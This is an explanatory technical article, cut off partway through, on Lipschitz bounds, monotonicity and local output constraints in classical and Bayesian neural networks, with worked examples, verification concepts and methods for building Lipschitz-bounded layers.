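# Lipschitz Bounds, Monotonicity and Local Output Constraints in Classical and Bayesian Neural Networks

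## Networks, bounded slope, monotonicity and distributions over weights

A neural network is a function with many weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit the function to data. The data rarely determine the function completely, and the people who need it often know more about how it should behave. An engineer may know that a small error in a sensor reading should not change the output much. A bank may insist that a risk score never drops when a customer's debts go up. The first requirement is a Lipschitz bound and the second is monotonicity, and both apply to all inputs. A doctor may know that patients with one combination of blood results need treatment. This is an output constraint, which limits the outputs the function may take for inputs in a stated set.

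Methods for building bounded slope and monotonicity into a network were developed mostly for classical networks, which have one fixed set of weights after training. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it is much less obvious what it would mean for "the network" to obey a bound.

### Layers and slopes

A feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which applies a linear map and then a nonlinear function. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, write layer $l$ as

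$$z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \phi(z_l).$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the vector arriving from the layer before (for the first layer, the input itself), the matrix $W_l$ holds the weights, $b_l$ is a vector of offsets called biases, and $\phi$ is the activation function. The last layer normally leaves $\phi$ out. Without $\phi$ the depth would be wasted, since a chain of linear maps is only another linear map. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units already make a usable toy network with one input:

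$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Its graph is flat to the left of zero, climbs with slope 2 until $x = 1$, and carries on with slope 1.

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x',$$

and the smallest $L$ for which this holds is its Lipschitz constant. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, put it geometrically: join any two points on the graph with a straight line, and the line is never steeper than $L$. The toy network has Lipschitz constant 2. The function $x^2$ has none on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper. For a differentiable function of several inputs the constant is the largest length its gradient reaches anywhere, provided the domain is convex, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out. The distance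 $\|x - x'\|$ is usually the ordinary Euclidean one, but some applications add up the absolute changes in each input instead, and a value of $L$ means little until somebody has fixed the distance.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard, so people usually use a Lipschitz bound, a number proved to be at least as large as the constant. The basic method multiplies the constants of the network's parts, because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. ReLU has constant 1, and a linear map's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the toy network, the first layer's spectral norm is $\sqrt{2}$ and the last layer's is $\sqrt{5}$, so the bound is about 3.2, more than 50% above the true constant of 2. Even the values quoted for single activation functions can be loose. Luo and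 colleagues found that earlier work had given the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, as 1, when the exact value is ¼.

Monotonicity is a condition on direction. A function is monotone in all its inputs if

$$x \le x' \text{ in every coordinate} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

For a differentiable function, monotonicity means $\partial f/\partial x_i \ge 0$ everywhere. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses this form. A monotone function may be flat in places. If the condition holds only for some chosen inputs, with the others held fixed, the function is partially monotone. The toy network is monotone. If its second coefficient changes from $-1$ to $-3$, the slope beyond $x = 1$ becomes $-1$, so the function is no longer monotone, although its Lipschitz constant is still 2. The function $x^3$ is monotone on the whole line but has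 no Lipschitz constant. Neither property therefore implies the other, and a network may need both.

### A warning about "smooth"

Papers on constrained networks often call the bounded rate of change "Lipschitz smoothness", but texts on optimisation use nearly the same words for a bound on the gradient's rate of change. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) defines a function as $L$-Lipschitz when its values change at a bounded rate, and $L$-smooth when its gradient does. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also treats $L$-smoothness as equivalent to a Lipschitz gradient. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, defines a $\beta$-smooth function as one that never rises above its tangent by more than $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y-x\|^2$, which is equivalent for convex functions. Chewi notes that this differs from "smooth" in pure mathematics, which means infinitely differentiable.

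In work on Lipschitz networks, including the Bayesian paper discussed below, "smoothness" means that the output has a bounded rate of change. In optimisation, it means that the gradient does. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, so it is not smooth in the optimisation sense for any constant. The function $x^2$ is 2-smooth in that sense but has no global Lipschitz constant. A theorem that assumes one property may therefore not hold for functions that have only the other.

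### What the properties are for

People usually want a small Lipschitz constant because it makes a network resistant to small changes in the input. Some of these changes occur because real-world data drift away from the training data, and others are malicious. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and a Lipschitz bound sets a minimum size for that alteration.

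CERN's LHCb experiment provides a working example of the second sort. Its trigger, the software that decides which particle collisions to keep, processes about 30 million collision events a second. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the small Lipschitz-bounded networks that identify muons and electrons in the trigger. The team compared these networks, in simulation, with identical ones whose bounds were too loose to matter. Under normal detector conditions, the two performed the same. When two muon stations were shifted 20 mm in opposite directions, the bounded network found 83% of muons and the unbounded one 75%, at the same rate of false alarms. With electron showers 30% wider than normal, the figures were 81% and 76%. The bound made almost no difference for small distortions, so it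 mainly protects against large ones, and the muon test goes well beyond any misalignment the experiment expects.

Under a monotonicity constraint, a higher dosage should not lower predicted toxicity and a larger debt should not lower predicted default risk, to take two examples from Krasnov and colleagues. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support as fields where regulation imposes monotonicity. In banking, at least, the requirement may be less direct. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, cites supervisory guidance that asks for risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and interprets it as requiring monotonicity in practice. On that reading, monotonicity is a norm rather than a hypothesis about the data, so a model that violates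 it is inadmissible however accurate it is. The condition must hold for every input, because an average over a test set can hide an applicant whose score moved the wrong way. The norm also excludes some useful information. A rising trend in a customer's balance may well predict trouble, but a higher earlier balance reduces the trend, so Tan's rule keeps the trend out of the score.

Constraining a network to be monotone can also make the fit more stable. Krasnov and colleagues trained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve instead of a single weight for each connection, on random polynomials that increase in every input. With six inputs, the monotone version had a mean squared error of 0.05 and the ordinary version 16,063. The targets were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the ordinary network had failed completely. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the constraint can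 prevent such failures than that it improves a fit that already works.

Sometimes the output's definition requires monotonicity or a Lipschitz bound. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network for the probability that a medical event has happened by time $t$, because this probability cannot fall as $t$ grows. Similarly, the Wasserstein-1 distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in average value that any 1-Lipschitz function can have under the two. Estimating it with a function twice as steep can give double the true distance.

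### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint holds by construction for every input it covers. A penalty or a prior encourages a soft constraint, but the trained network may still violate it. Anil and colleagues divide earlier Lipschitz methods along this line. Penalties on the gradient during training perform well in practice but do not guarantee a bound over the whole input space, whereas limits on each layer's weight matrix do guarantee one but reduce the range of functions the network can represent. The difference matters most far from the training data, where the penalty was never applied but a constraint in the architecture still holds.

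*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes networks in a later stage of the LHCb trigger that combine architectural constraints with a training penalty. The architecture makes them Lipschitz-bounded and monotone in two inputs. One is the minimum transverse momentum, so a higher value must raise the score when everything else is fixed. The physicists also want the score not to fall for particles that live a long time, but lifetime is not an input, and no architecture can guarantee monotonicity in a quantity the network doesn't receive. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss. For simulated decays with two reconstructed tracks, the penalty reduced the fitted decline in selection efficiency at long lifetimes from 24.9 to 11.2 per nanosecond.

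### A distribution over the weights

Training a classical network produces one set of weights $w$ and says nothing about how many other sets would have fitted the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps track of them. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if the weights were $w$; in regression it usually comes from assuming Gaussian noise around the network's output, and in classification it is the probability the network gives to the classes actually observed. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

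$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

To predict at a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

The main reason to use a distribution over weights is that the prediction spreads out at inputs $x$ where plausible weights give different outputs. Drawing one $w$ from the distribution gives a sampled network, which is an ordinary classical network. The posterior mean function is the average output of all sampled networks at each input, weighted by the posterior.

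Suppose a model has one weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, and $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. If we observe $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the posterior over $w$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½. The posterior mean function is the line $y = x$, and the sampled networks are lines through the origin whose slopes vary around 1.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over thousands of weights, because $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of those weights. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) use three common approximations in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

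Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In practice it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

which rewards fitting the data and charges for straying from the prior (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another). Bayes by Backprop is the best-known version. Every weight now needs a mean and a spread, so the number of parameters doubles, and the method tends to understate uncertainty.

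Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling moves through weight space so that, if run for long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual choice for networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses equations of motion from mechanics. It is the most faithful method and the slowest. For a toy network with ten hidden units, Yang and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 samples and then kept every tenth until they had 1,000. The third approach, Stein variational gradient descent, moves a group of particles, each a complete set of weights, towards probable regions while pushing them apart. Yang and colleagues used 50 particles in their experiments.

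All three average the predictions of a finite collection of sampled networks, but the resulting distributions differ. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs confirmed that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the true posterior. Anyone claiming that "the posterior" satisfies some constraint therefore has to specify which distribution they mean.

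### Priors on weights, knowledge about functions

A Bayesian would naturally put knowledge from outside the data into the prior. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior is on the weights, but the knowledge here is about the function. Any prior on weights induces a prior on functions, as *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out, but it is hard to derive either one from the other.

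A bound on a network's slope is hard to express as a distribution over its weights, even when there are only two. In $f(x) = b\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$ with $a$ positive, the slope is $ab$ for $x > 0$, so infinitely many pairs $(a, b)$ give the same function. Keeping the slope at most 1 in size requires $|ab| \le 1$, a region bounded by hyperbolas. Independent Gaussians on $a$ and $b$ always put some probability outside that region. In a deep network, the corresponding region is too complicated to write down. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Bayesian networks, calls formulating a good prior on weights "virtually impossible" for this reason. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, say that the default, an independent Gaussian on every weight, is convenient but rarely translates into a meaningful constraint on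 the output.

The link between a Bayesian neural network's prior over weights and its prior over functions is well understood in one case. As the layers grow infinitely wide, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions specified by how strongly the outputs at any two inputs correlate. But the activation function fixes those correlations, so the user cannot choose them freely. Alberts and Bilionis design a weight prior whose draws resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. Yang and colleagues instead use a prior that favours weights for which the network's outputs obey a stated rule at sampled inputs.

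### The remark of 2020

Yang and colleagues briefly discussed earlier work on what they called global functional properties. Their examples were Lipschitz smoothness, citing Anil and colleagues, and monotonicity, citing a 2017 paper by Seungil You and colleagues on deep lattice networks. They wrote that these constraints differ from output constraints, which can apply to a local region of the input space, and that this work had concentrated on classical rather than Bayesian networks.

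The paper is not quite consistent on the second point. Its introduction lists the same article by Anil and colleagues among recent efforts to bring functional knowledge into Bayesian networks. The later paragraph is correct, because Anil and colleagues constrain the weight matrices of networks with a single set of weights each and place no distribution over those weights.

Yang and colleagues did not say why the work had stopped at classical networks, and the one-weight model suggests that extending it to Bayesian networks is not straightforward. The model's posterior mean function rises everywhere, but about 8% of its sampled networks slope downwards. Whether the model counts as monotone depends on whether the condition applies to the mean function or to the sampled networks, a choice that does not arise with fixed weights. This leaves open why Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity were confined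 to classical networks, and how far they still are.

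## Deciding whether the knowledge is a global property or a local output constraint

Scope alone does not fully distinguish output constraints from Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity. Yang and colleagues drew the distinction by noting that an output constraint can apply to one region of the input space. However, one of their toy problems uses an output constraint that covers every input: it requires $xy \ge 0$, so that the output $y$ never has the opposite sign to the input $x$. Monotonicity can also hold in only one region, as when a drug's effect rises with the dose up to a certain amount and then levels off or falls.

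A rule can restrict each output by itself, or it can be a pair rule, which compares the outputs at two inputs. This distinction matters at least as much as scope, and the two together give four kinds of knowledge.

| | Covers all inputs | Covers a region |
|---|---|---|
| **Compares two outputs** | The risk score never falls when debt rises | Near this one input, no two outputs differ by more than 0.05 |
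| **Restricts each output by itself** | The output is never negative | Treat patients with these blood results |

The contrast drawn in 2020 was between a global property, which belongs in the top left cell of the table, and a local output constraint, which belongs in the bottom right. The other two cells are just as common in practice. For example, a Lipschitz bound may cover only a small neighbourhood. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists global and local Lipschitz bounds as separate ways to certify a classifier.

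Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, classify rules by the same two questions. They write a rule as

$$\forall x_1, \dots, x_k:\quad Q(x_1, \dots, x_k) \Rightarrow R(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)),$$

where $Q$ is a condition on the inputs and $R$ a condition on the outputs. An output constraint has $k = 1$ and a pair rule has $k = 2$. Their use of "local" differs from that of Yang and colleagues, however. For Francobaldi and colleagues, a rule is local if it depends on particular data points, and global if it also holds away from the data. A treatment rule for a kind of patient who never appears in the training set is therefore global in their vocabulary, although it covers only part of the input space and Yang and colleagues would call it local. "All inputs" also needs care, because in verification it usually means all inputs in a bounded box. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying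 Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, let the application fix the box, such as the range of possible pixel values. A guarantee over the box does not extend past its edge.

### Properties of one run and of several

A quick test of whether a rule is an output constraint is to take two functions that obey it and build a third that copies one of them at some inputs and the other at the rest. If the rule is an output constraint, the third function must obey it too, because each of its outputs was already allowed at that input. A rule that relates the outputs at two inputs usually fails this test. For example, the constant functions 0 and 1 are both non-decreasing and have Lipschitz constant 0, but the function that equals 1 below zero and 0 from zero upwards jumps down at zero, which violates both monotonicity and any Lipschitz bound.

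Computer scientists drew the same distinction to specify secure software. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the record of one execution of a program. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable programs, each represented by all its traces together, so it can depend on how one execution compares with another. For example, keeping the mean response time below one second within each execution is a trace property, but keeping the mean over all executions below one second is a hyperproperty, because one slow execution is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

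For a network, one execution is one input together with the output it produces, so an output constraint is a trace property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) classifies a requirement that a classifier's confidence exceed some threshold at every input as a trace property, even though it covers all inputs, and a Lipschitz bound as a hyperproperty. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) adds that monotonicity is a hyperproperty of the mildest kind, two-safety, meaning that a counterexample needs only two executions. For example, if two loan applicants differ only in income and the one who earns more gets a worse decision, the two applications together refute monotonicity, but neither does so alone. *CertiFair* (2022) makes the same point about individual fairness, the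 requirement that a network treat similar people similarly.

Some useful knowledge relates the outputs at more than two input points. In *Global Optimization Networks*, Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022) build networks whose output has a single peak, for problems such as finding a patient's best dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine. If the peak's location is known, the single-peak property amounts to two monotonicity rules, one for each side. If the location is unknown and there is one input variable, two points can't disprove the property, because they could both lie on the way up or on the way down. A counterexample needs three points, with the middle output lower than the other two.

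Some rules concern whole populations. Demographic parity, for example, requires that two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, and a handful of individual decisions can't show whether a network satisfies it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless imposed it as an output constraint. In their simulated hiring task, they set the desired probability of a positive decision equal to the applicant's skill, regardless of group. This target gives equal rates only if average skill is the same in both groups. They could convert the rule this way only because they could specify the right output for every applicant, which is much more than demographic parity requires.

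### Stability around one input

A small change can move the rule in the top right cell of the table to another cell. Verification papers usually define local robustness as requiring every input near a chosen point $x_0$ to receive the same class as $x_0$. Seshia and colleagues count this as a trace property, although it looks like a pair rule. Boetius and Leue explain that $x_0$ is fixed, so its class is known and one run of the network at a nearby input is enough to reveal a violation. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formulates local robustness with one variable input and global robustness with two.

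That argument works for a trained network because we can compute its class at $x_0$. Before training, it works only if someone supplies the class, as in "every image within this distance of this photograph is a stop sign", which is a local output constraint. The statement "every image within this distance gets the same class as the photograph, whichever class that is" remains a comparison between outputs until the network is trained.

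The requirement also becomes too strict when it is applied around every input instead of a single centre. Boetius and Leue point out that if every two nearby inputs must receive the same class, the network has to give all inputs the same class, because any input can be reached from any other in small steps and the class cannot change at any step. They describe two repairs. The rule can limit how far the class scores move instead of forbidding a change of class, or the network can have an extra class for inputs where it is not robust. Athavale and colleagues chose a third, which applies the rule only to pairs where the network is confident about at least one input.

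Limiting how far the outputs can move is closely related to a Lipschitz bound. Fukuda and colleagues call a network globally robust if any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other have outputs within $\delta$. An $L$-Lipschitz network satisfies this with $\delta = L\varepsilon$, provided both conditions measure distance in the same way. The converse is false for a single choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because the output could still change by $\delta$ over an arbitrarily short distance. A Lipschitz bound is equivalent to global robustness for every $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = L\varepsilon$ and the same $L$ throughout.

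Pair rules are also easy to write incorrectly. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity in one chosen input orders the two values of that input but leaves the other inputs free. Taken literally, this prevents the function from depending on any other input, because two points with the same value of the chosen input are in order both ways round and so must have equal outputs. Francobaldi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the two points to be equal in every other input.

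Until recently, the standard tools handled output constraints much better than rules about pairs of inputs. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, assumed one network with one input and one output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observed that VNN-LIB could not express hyperproperties without special tooling. People worked around this by merging copies of a network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction by letting one query refer to several copies of the same network. The intended uses include checking monotonicity and global robustness.

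### What a known value implies elsewhere

The difference between pair rules and output constraints also determines how far a piece of data reaches. Suppose $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz and its value at $x_1$ is $y_1$. At distance $d$ from $x_1$, the output can differ from $y_1$ by at most $Ld$. Each further known value $y_i$ at $x_i$ adds a restriction of the same form, and $f$ has to satisfy all of them:

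$$\max_i \big[\,y_i - L\|x - x_i\|\,\big] \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i \big[\,y_i + L\|x - x_i\|\,\big].$$

These are the McShane–Whitney limits. No sharper ones are possible for a function with a single output, because the limits are themselves $L$-Lipschitz functions. By the triangle inequality, moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each expression in brackets by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, so the largest and smallest of them change by no more than that. *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (2018) goes through the steps for the lower limit. Both limits pass through all the known values as long as

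$$|y_i - y_j| \le L\|x_i - x_j\| \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

If any pair violates this condition, no $L$-Lipschitz function fits the values. If none does, any weighted average of the two limits also fits, so $f(x)$ can take any value between them. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the limits to measure how strongly the data constrain the output at a new input.

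Take $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. With a Lipschitz bound of $L = 2$, the value at 0.5 lies between 0 and 1, and the value at 2 lies between $-1$ and 3. With $L = 1$, the value at 0.5 must be exactly 0.5. A tighter bound therefore narrows the range of values the function can take away from the data. If $L$ is less than 1, no function fits both points.

For networks with several outputs, applying the formula to each output separately can enlarge the overall Lipschitz constant by a factor that depends on the number of outputs, as *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) sets out. With Euclidean distances, though, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that some function fits the values and keeps the original constant, so the check on pairs is still valid. The check also requires a common $L$ for all points. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) extends functions that have a finite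 constant at each point but may not have a common one. Knowing only that such pointwise constants exist puts no numerical limit on the output at a new input.

Monotonicity has limits of its own. If $f$ is monotone in all its inputs, then

$$\max\{y_i : x_i \le x\} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min\{y_i : x_i \ge x\},$$

where $x_i \le x$ again has to hold in every coordinate. When no known input lies below $x$, there is no lower limit, and when none lies above it there is no upper one. In the example with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, the value at 0.5 again lies between 0 and 1. At 2 it is at least 1 and could be anything above that. Lipschitz limits weaken steadily with distance. Monotone limits don't weaken at all, but each known value supplies only one of the two.

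With many inputs, monotonicity often gives no limits on the output at a new point, because it relates two points only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and continuous, two random points meet this condition with probability $2^{1-d}$ for $d$ inputs, or 1 in 512 for ten. Partial monotonicity is weaker still, since it also requires the two points to agree exactly in every non-monotone coordinate.

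A Lipschitz bound repairs much of this. Write $v^+$ for the vector $v$ with its negative entries replaced by zero. If $f$ is both monotone in every input and $L$-Lipschitz on a box, then

$$f(x) \le y_i + L\,\|(x - x_i)^+\|, \qquad f(x) \ge y_i - L\,\|(x_i - x)^+\|.$$

To derive the upper limit, let $z$ take the larger of $x$ and $x_i$ in each coordinate. Monotonicity gives $f(x) \le f(z)$. The distance from $x_i$ to $z$ is $\|(x - x_i)^+\|$, so the Lipschitz bound gives $f(z) \le f(x_i) + L\|(x - x_i)^+\|$. The lower limit follows in the same way. In the example with $L = 2$, the value at 2 now lies between 1 and 3. For a partially monotone function, the formula keeps the full difference in the coordinates without a monotonicity rule. The known value at $x_i$ then restricts the output even at inputs that differ from $x_i$ in those coordinates.

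An output constraint restricts a function's value at each input separately, so knowing the value at one input doesn't further narrow the value at another. If a function obeys the constraint inside its region, its outputs outside the region can be anything. Even when the constraint covers all inputs, it doesn't link their values. For example, if outputs are never negative and $f(0) = 5$, we still know only that $f(0.1)$ is non-negative.

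In practice, a trained network spreads the effect of an output constraint slightly beyond the region where it applies. In one toy problem, Yang and colleagues found that their constrained network's uncertainty shrank smoothly as inputs approached the restricted region and matched that of an unconstrained network everywhere else. The shrinking near the region comes from the network's bias toward functions that change gradually, not from the constraint. Their constraint $xy \ge 0$ shows a similar effect. It requires the output $y$ to be at least zero when $x$ is positive and at most zero when $x$ is negative, so any continuous function that satisfies it passes through the origin, and the network's uncertainty narrowed most around there. Adding a Lipschitz bound $L$ makes this effect exact by keeping the output at $x$ within $L|x|$ of zero.

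### A conflict worked through

In the toy problem with the restricted region, Yang and colleagues required outputs strictly between 2.5 and 3 for all $x$ from $-0.3$ to 0.3. Suppose we also had an exact measurement, invented here for illustration, of 0 at $x = 0.8$. This measurement alone does not conflict with the constraint, because it lies outside the region.

Adding a Lipschitz bound of 2 makes the rule impossible to satisfy. The edge of the region at 0.3 is 0.5 away from the measurement, so the output there can be at most $0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, but the rule requires more than 2.5. To satisfy the rule, the function must drop by more than 2.5 between the edge and the measurement, so its Lipschitz constant must exceed $2.5 / 0.5 = 5$.

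Making the region smaller doesn't help, because every point in it is too close to the measurement. With a Lipschitz bound of 2, the output can exceed 2.5 only at points more than 1.25 away, which on this side means $x < -0.45$. Allowing for measurement error helps only if the measurement could be wrong by more than 1.5, since a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 that obeys the rule must be above 1.5 at $x = 0.8$.

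Whether monotonicity is compatible with the rule depends on its direction. If the function must be increasing, its output at $x = 0.3$ can't exceed its output at $x = 0.8$, which is 0. This contradicts the rule, whatever the Lipschitz bound. A decreasing function can satisfy the rule by staying at 2.75 up to $x = 0.3$, falling in a straight line to 0 at $x = 0.8$ and remaining there. Its steepest slope has magnitude 5.5.

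With a workable Lipschitz bound, the rule also constrains the output outside its region. For example, neither the rule nor the measurement applies directly at $x = 0.5$. If $L = 6$, the rule implies that the output there is above $2.5 - 6 \times 0.2 = 1.3$, and the measurement implies that it is at most $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$. Without a Lipschitz bound, any output would be possible at that point.

Monotonicity can also extend an output constraint, which could save work in real applications. One of Yang and colleagues' clinical rules requires treatment when creatinine and blood urea nitrogen are high and urine output is low. If the predicted probability of treatment also had to rise with the two blood values and fall with urine output, it would be enough to enforce the rule for patients who only just meet all three thresholds, for every combination of the other five of the dataset's eight features.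 Patients further past the thresholds would then have a predicted probability at least as high. Yang and colleagues did not impose monotonicity here, and a clinician would have to judge whether it is medically correct.

### A compatibility test before training

The same reasoning gives a test that needs no network. Each piece of knowledge defines an interval of acceptable outputs, from $a(x)$ to $b(x)$, at the inputs it covers. A rule about a region gives the same interval throughout the region. A measurement $y$ gives the interval from $y - t$ to $y + t$, where $t$ is the largest acceptable error. If both a rule and a measurement cover an input, the output must lie in the overlap of their intervals. If the overlap is empty, the rule and the measurement contradict each other, and no function can satisfy both.

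For closed intervals, the conditions for a suitable function to exist are then:

| Required of the function | Condition on every pair of covered inputs $x$, $x'$ |
|---|---|
| $L$-Lipschitz | $a(x) - b(x') \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ |
| Monotone in all inputs | $a(x) \le b(x')$ whenever $x \le x'$ |
| Both | $a(x) - b(x') \le L\,\|(x - x')^+\|$ |

Each condition is necessary because the output at $x$ must be at least $a(x)$ while the output at $x'$ is at most $b(x')$. The Lipschitz condition is also sufficient, because the upper McShane–Whitney limit, with $b(x')$ in place of the known values, is an $L$-Lipschitz function that stays within every interval. When both properties are required, the formula with $(x - x')^+$ gives a function that has both and stays within every interval. The condition for monotonicity alone also guarantees a function, but that function may have jumps. A network with a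 continuous activation can't have jumps, so it may have to rise very steeply instead.

For a rule on a box-shaped region and a measurement outside it, only the point of the box nearest the measurement matters. The Lipschitz constant must be at least the gap between the measurement's interval and the rule's interval, divided by the distance from the measurement to the box. The largest such ratio over all rule-measurement pairs is the smallest constant that could work. In the worked example it is $2.5 / 0.5 = 5$, and because the rule's inequality is strict, the constant must exceed 5.

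The clinical training set of Yang and colleagues has about 405,000 patients and two treatment rules. Comparing every patient with each rule takes only about 810,000 calculations, while comparing every patient with every other takes about 82 billion. It therefore makes sense to check the rules against the data first, and then to search the data for close neighbours with very different outputs. In classification, the intervals should apply to the network's probability or score, not to the recorded labels. A single untreated patient inside the "treat" region is evidence against the rule, but is still compatible with a treatment probability of 90%.

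The test needs a change when a rule forbids a middle band of outputs but allows values above and below it. Yang and colleagues also tried such a rule, which excluded outputs from 1 to 2.5 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. A continuous function can't cross the band inside the region, so it has to stay above or below it throughout, and one can run the test once for each case. With $m$ such regions there are $2^m$ combinations, so this is practical only when $m$ is small.

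A failed test rules out every network, because no function meets all the requirements. A pass shows only that some function does, and a particular network may be unable to represent it. This matters most for Lipschitz bounds, because a network's architecture usually limits a computed bound rather than the true constant, and the two can be far apart even in a network with two ReLU units. If the computed bound must stay below 5.5, the network's steepest slope may be well below the 5 that the example requires. The limit on the computed bound must therefore exceed the smallest constant that passes the test, by a margin that depends on how loose the bound is for that architecture.

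## Building a network with a known Lipschitz bound

How far a computed bound lies above the true constant depends mostly on the network's layers. For layers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_l$, the product of their constants is the composition bound:

$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \text{Lip}(\phi_1) \times \dots \times \text{Lip}(\phi_l).$$

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) lists the Lipschitz constants of common layers for Euclidean distance and two other distances. When distance is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate (the infinity-norm), a linear map's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. When distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the constant is the largest such sum in any column. Most activation functions and pooling layers have a constant of at most 1 for all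 three distances.

The absolute value shows how loose the product can be. Written with ReLU it is

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

so the first layer's matrix is the column $(1, -1)^\top$ and the last layer's is the row $(1, 1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the bound 2 for a function whose constant is 1. The bound allows for both hidden units responding to a change in $x$ at once, but at any $x$ other than 0 one of them is stuck at zero. Row sums and column sums also give 2. The error compounds with depth: taking the absolute value ten times in a row has the same effect as taking it once, yet the product for that network is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

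If every layer has norm 1, the product of the norms is 1 at any depth, and multiplying the output by $L$ gives an $L$-Lipschitz network. Dividing both matrices above by $\sqrt{2}$ meets this limit, but the network then computes $|x|/2$, which has half the slope of the original function. Most of the constructions below try to keep the bound at 1 without losing slope in this way.

Residual connections and attention, both common components, need special treatment. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, $x + g(x)$, and Gouk and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by $1 + \text{Lip}(g)$. With 20 such blocks, each containing a 1-Lipschitz $g$, the bound is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Attention, the central component of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form because it multiplies the input by itself, much as $x^2$ does. Brau, Piras and colleagues (*Lipschitz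 Thinking*, 2026) describe modified versions that have one, but know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods for controlling a layer by whether the constraint acts in the training loss, in a map from free parameters to weights, or in the optimiser. Many of the methods aim for an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix with $W^\top W = I$. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues describe the rectangular case. A matrix with more rows than columns can still preserve every length. One with fewer rows than columns must map some nonzero vectors to zero, but it need not lengthen any vector.

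### Penalising departures from orthogonality

*Parseval Networks* (2017) introduced a penalty on each weight matrix,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2,$$

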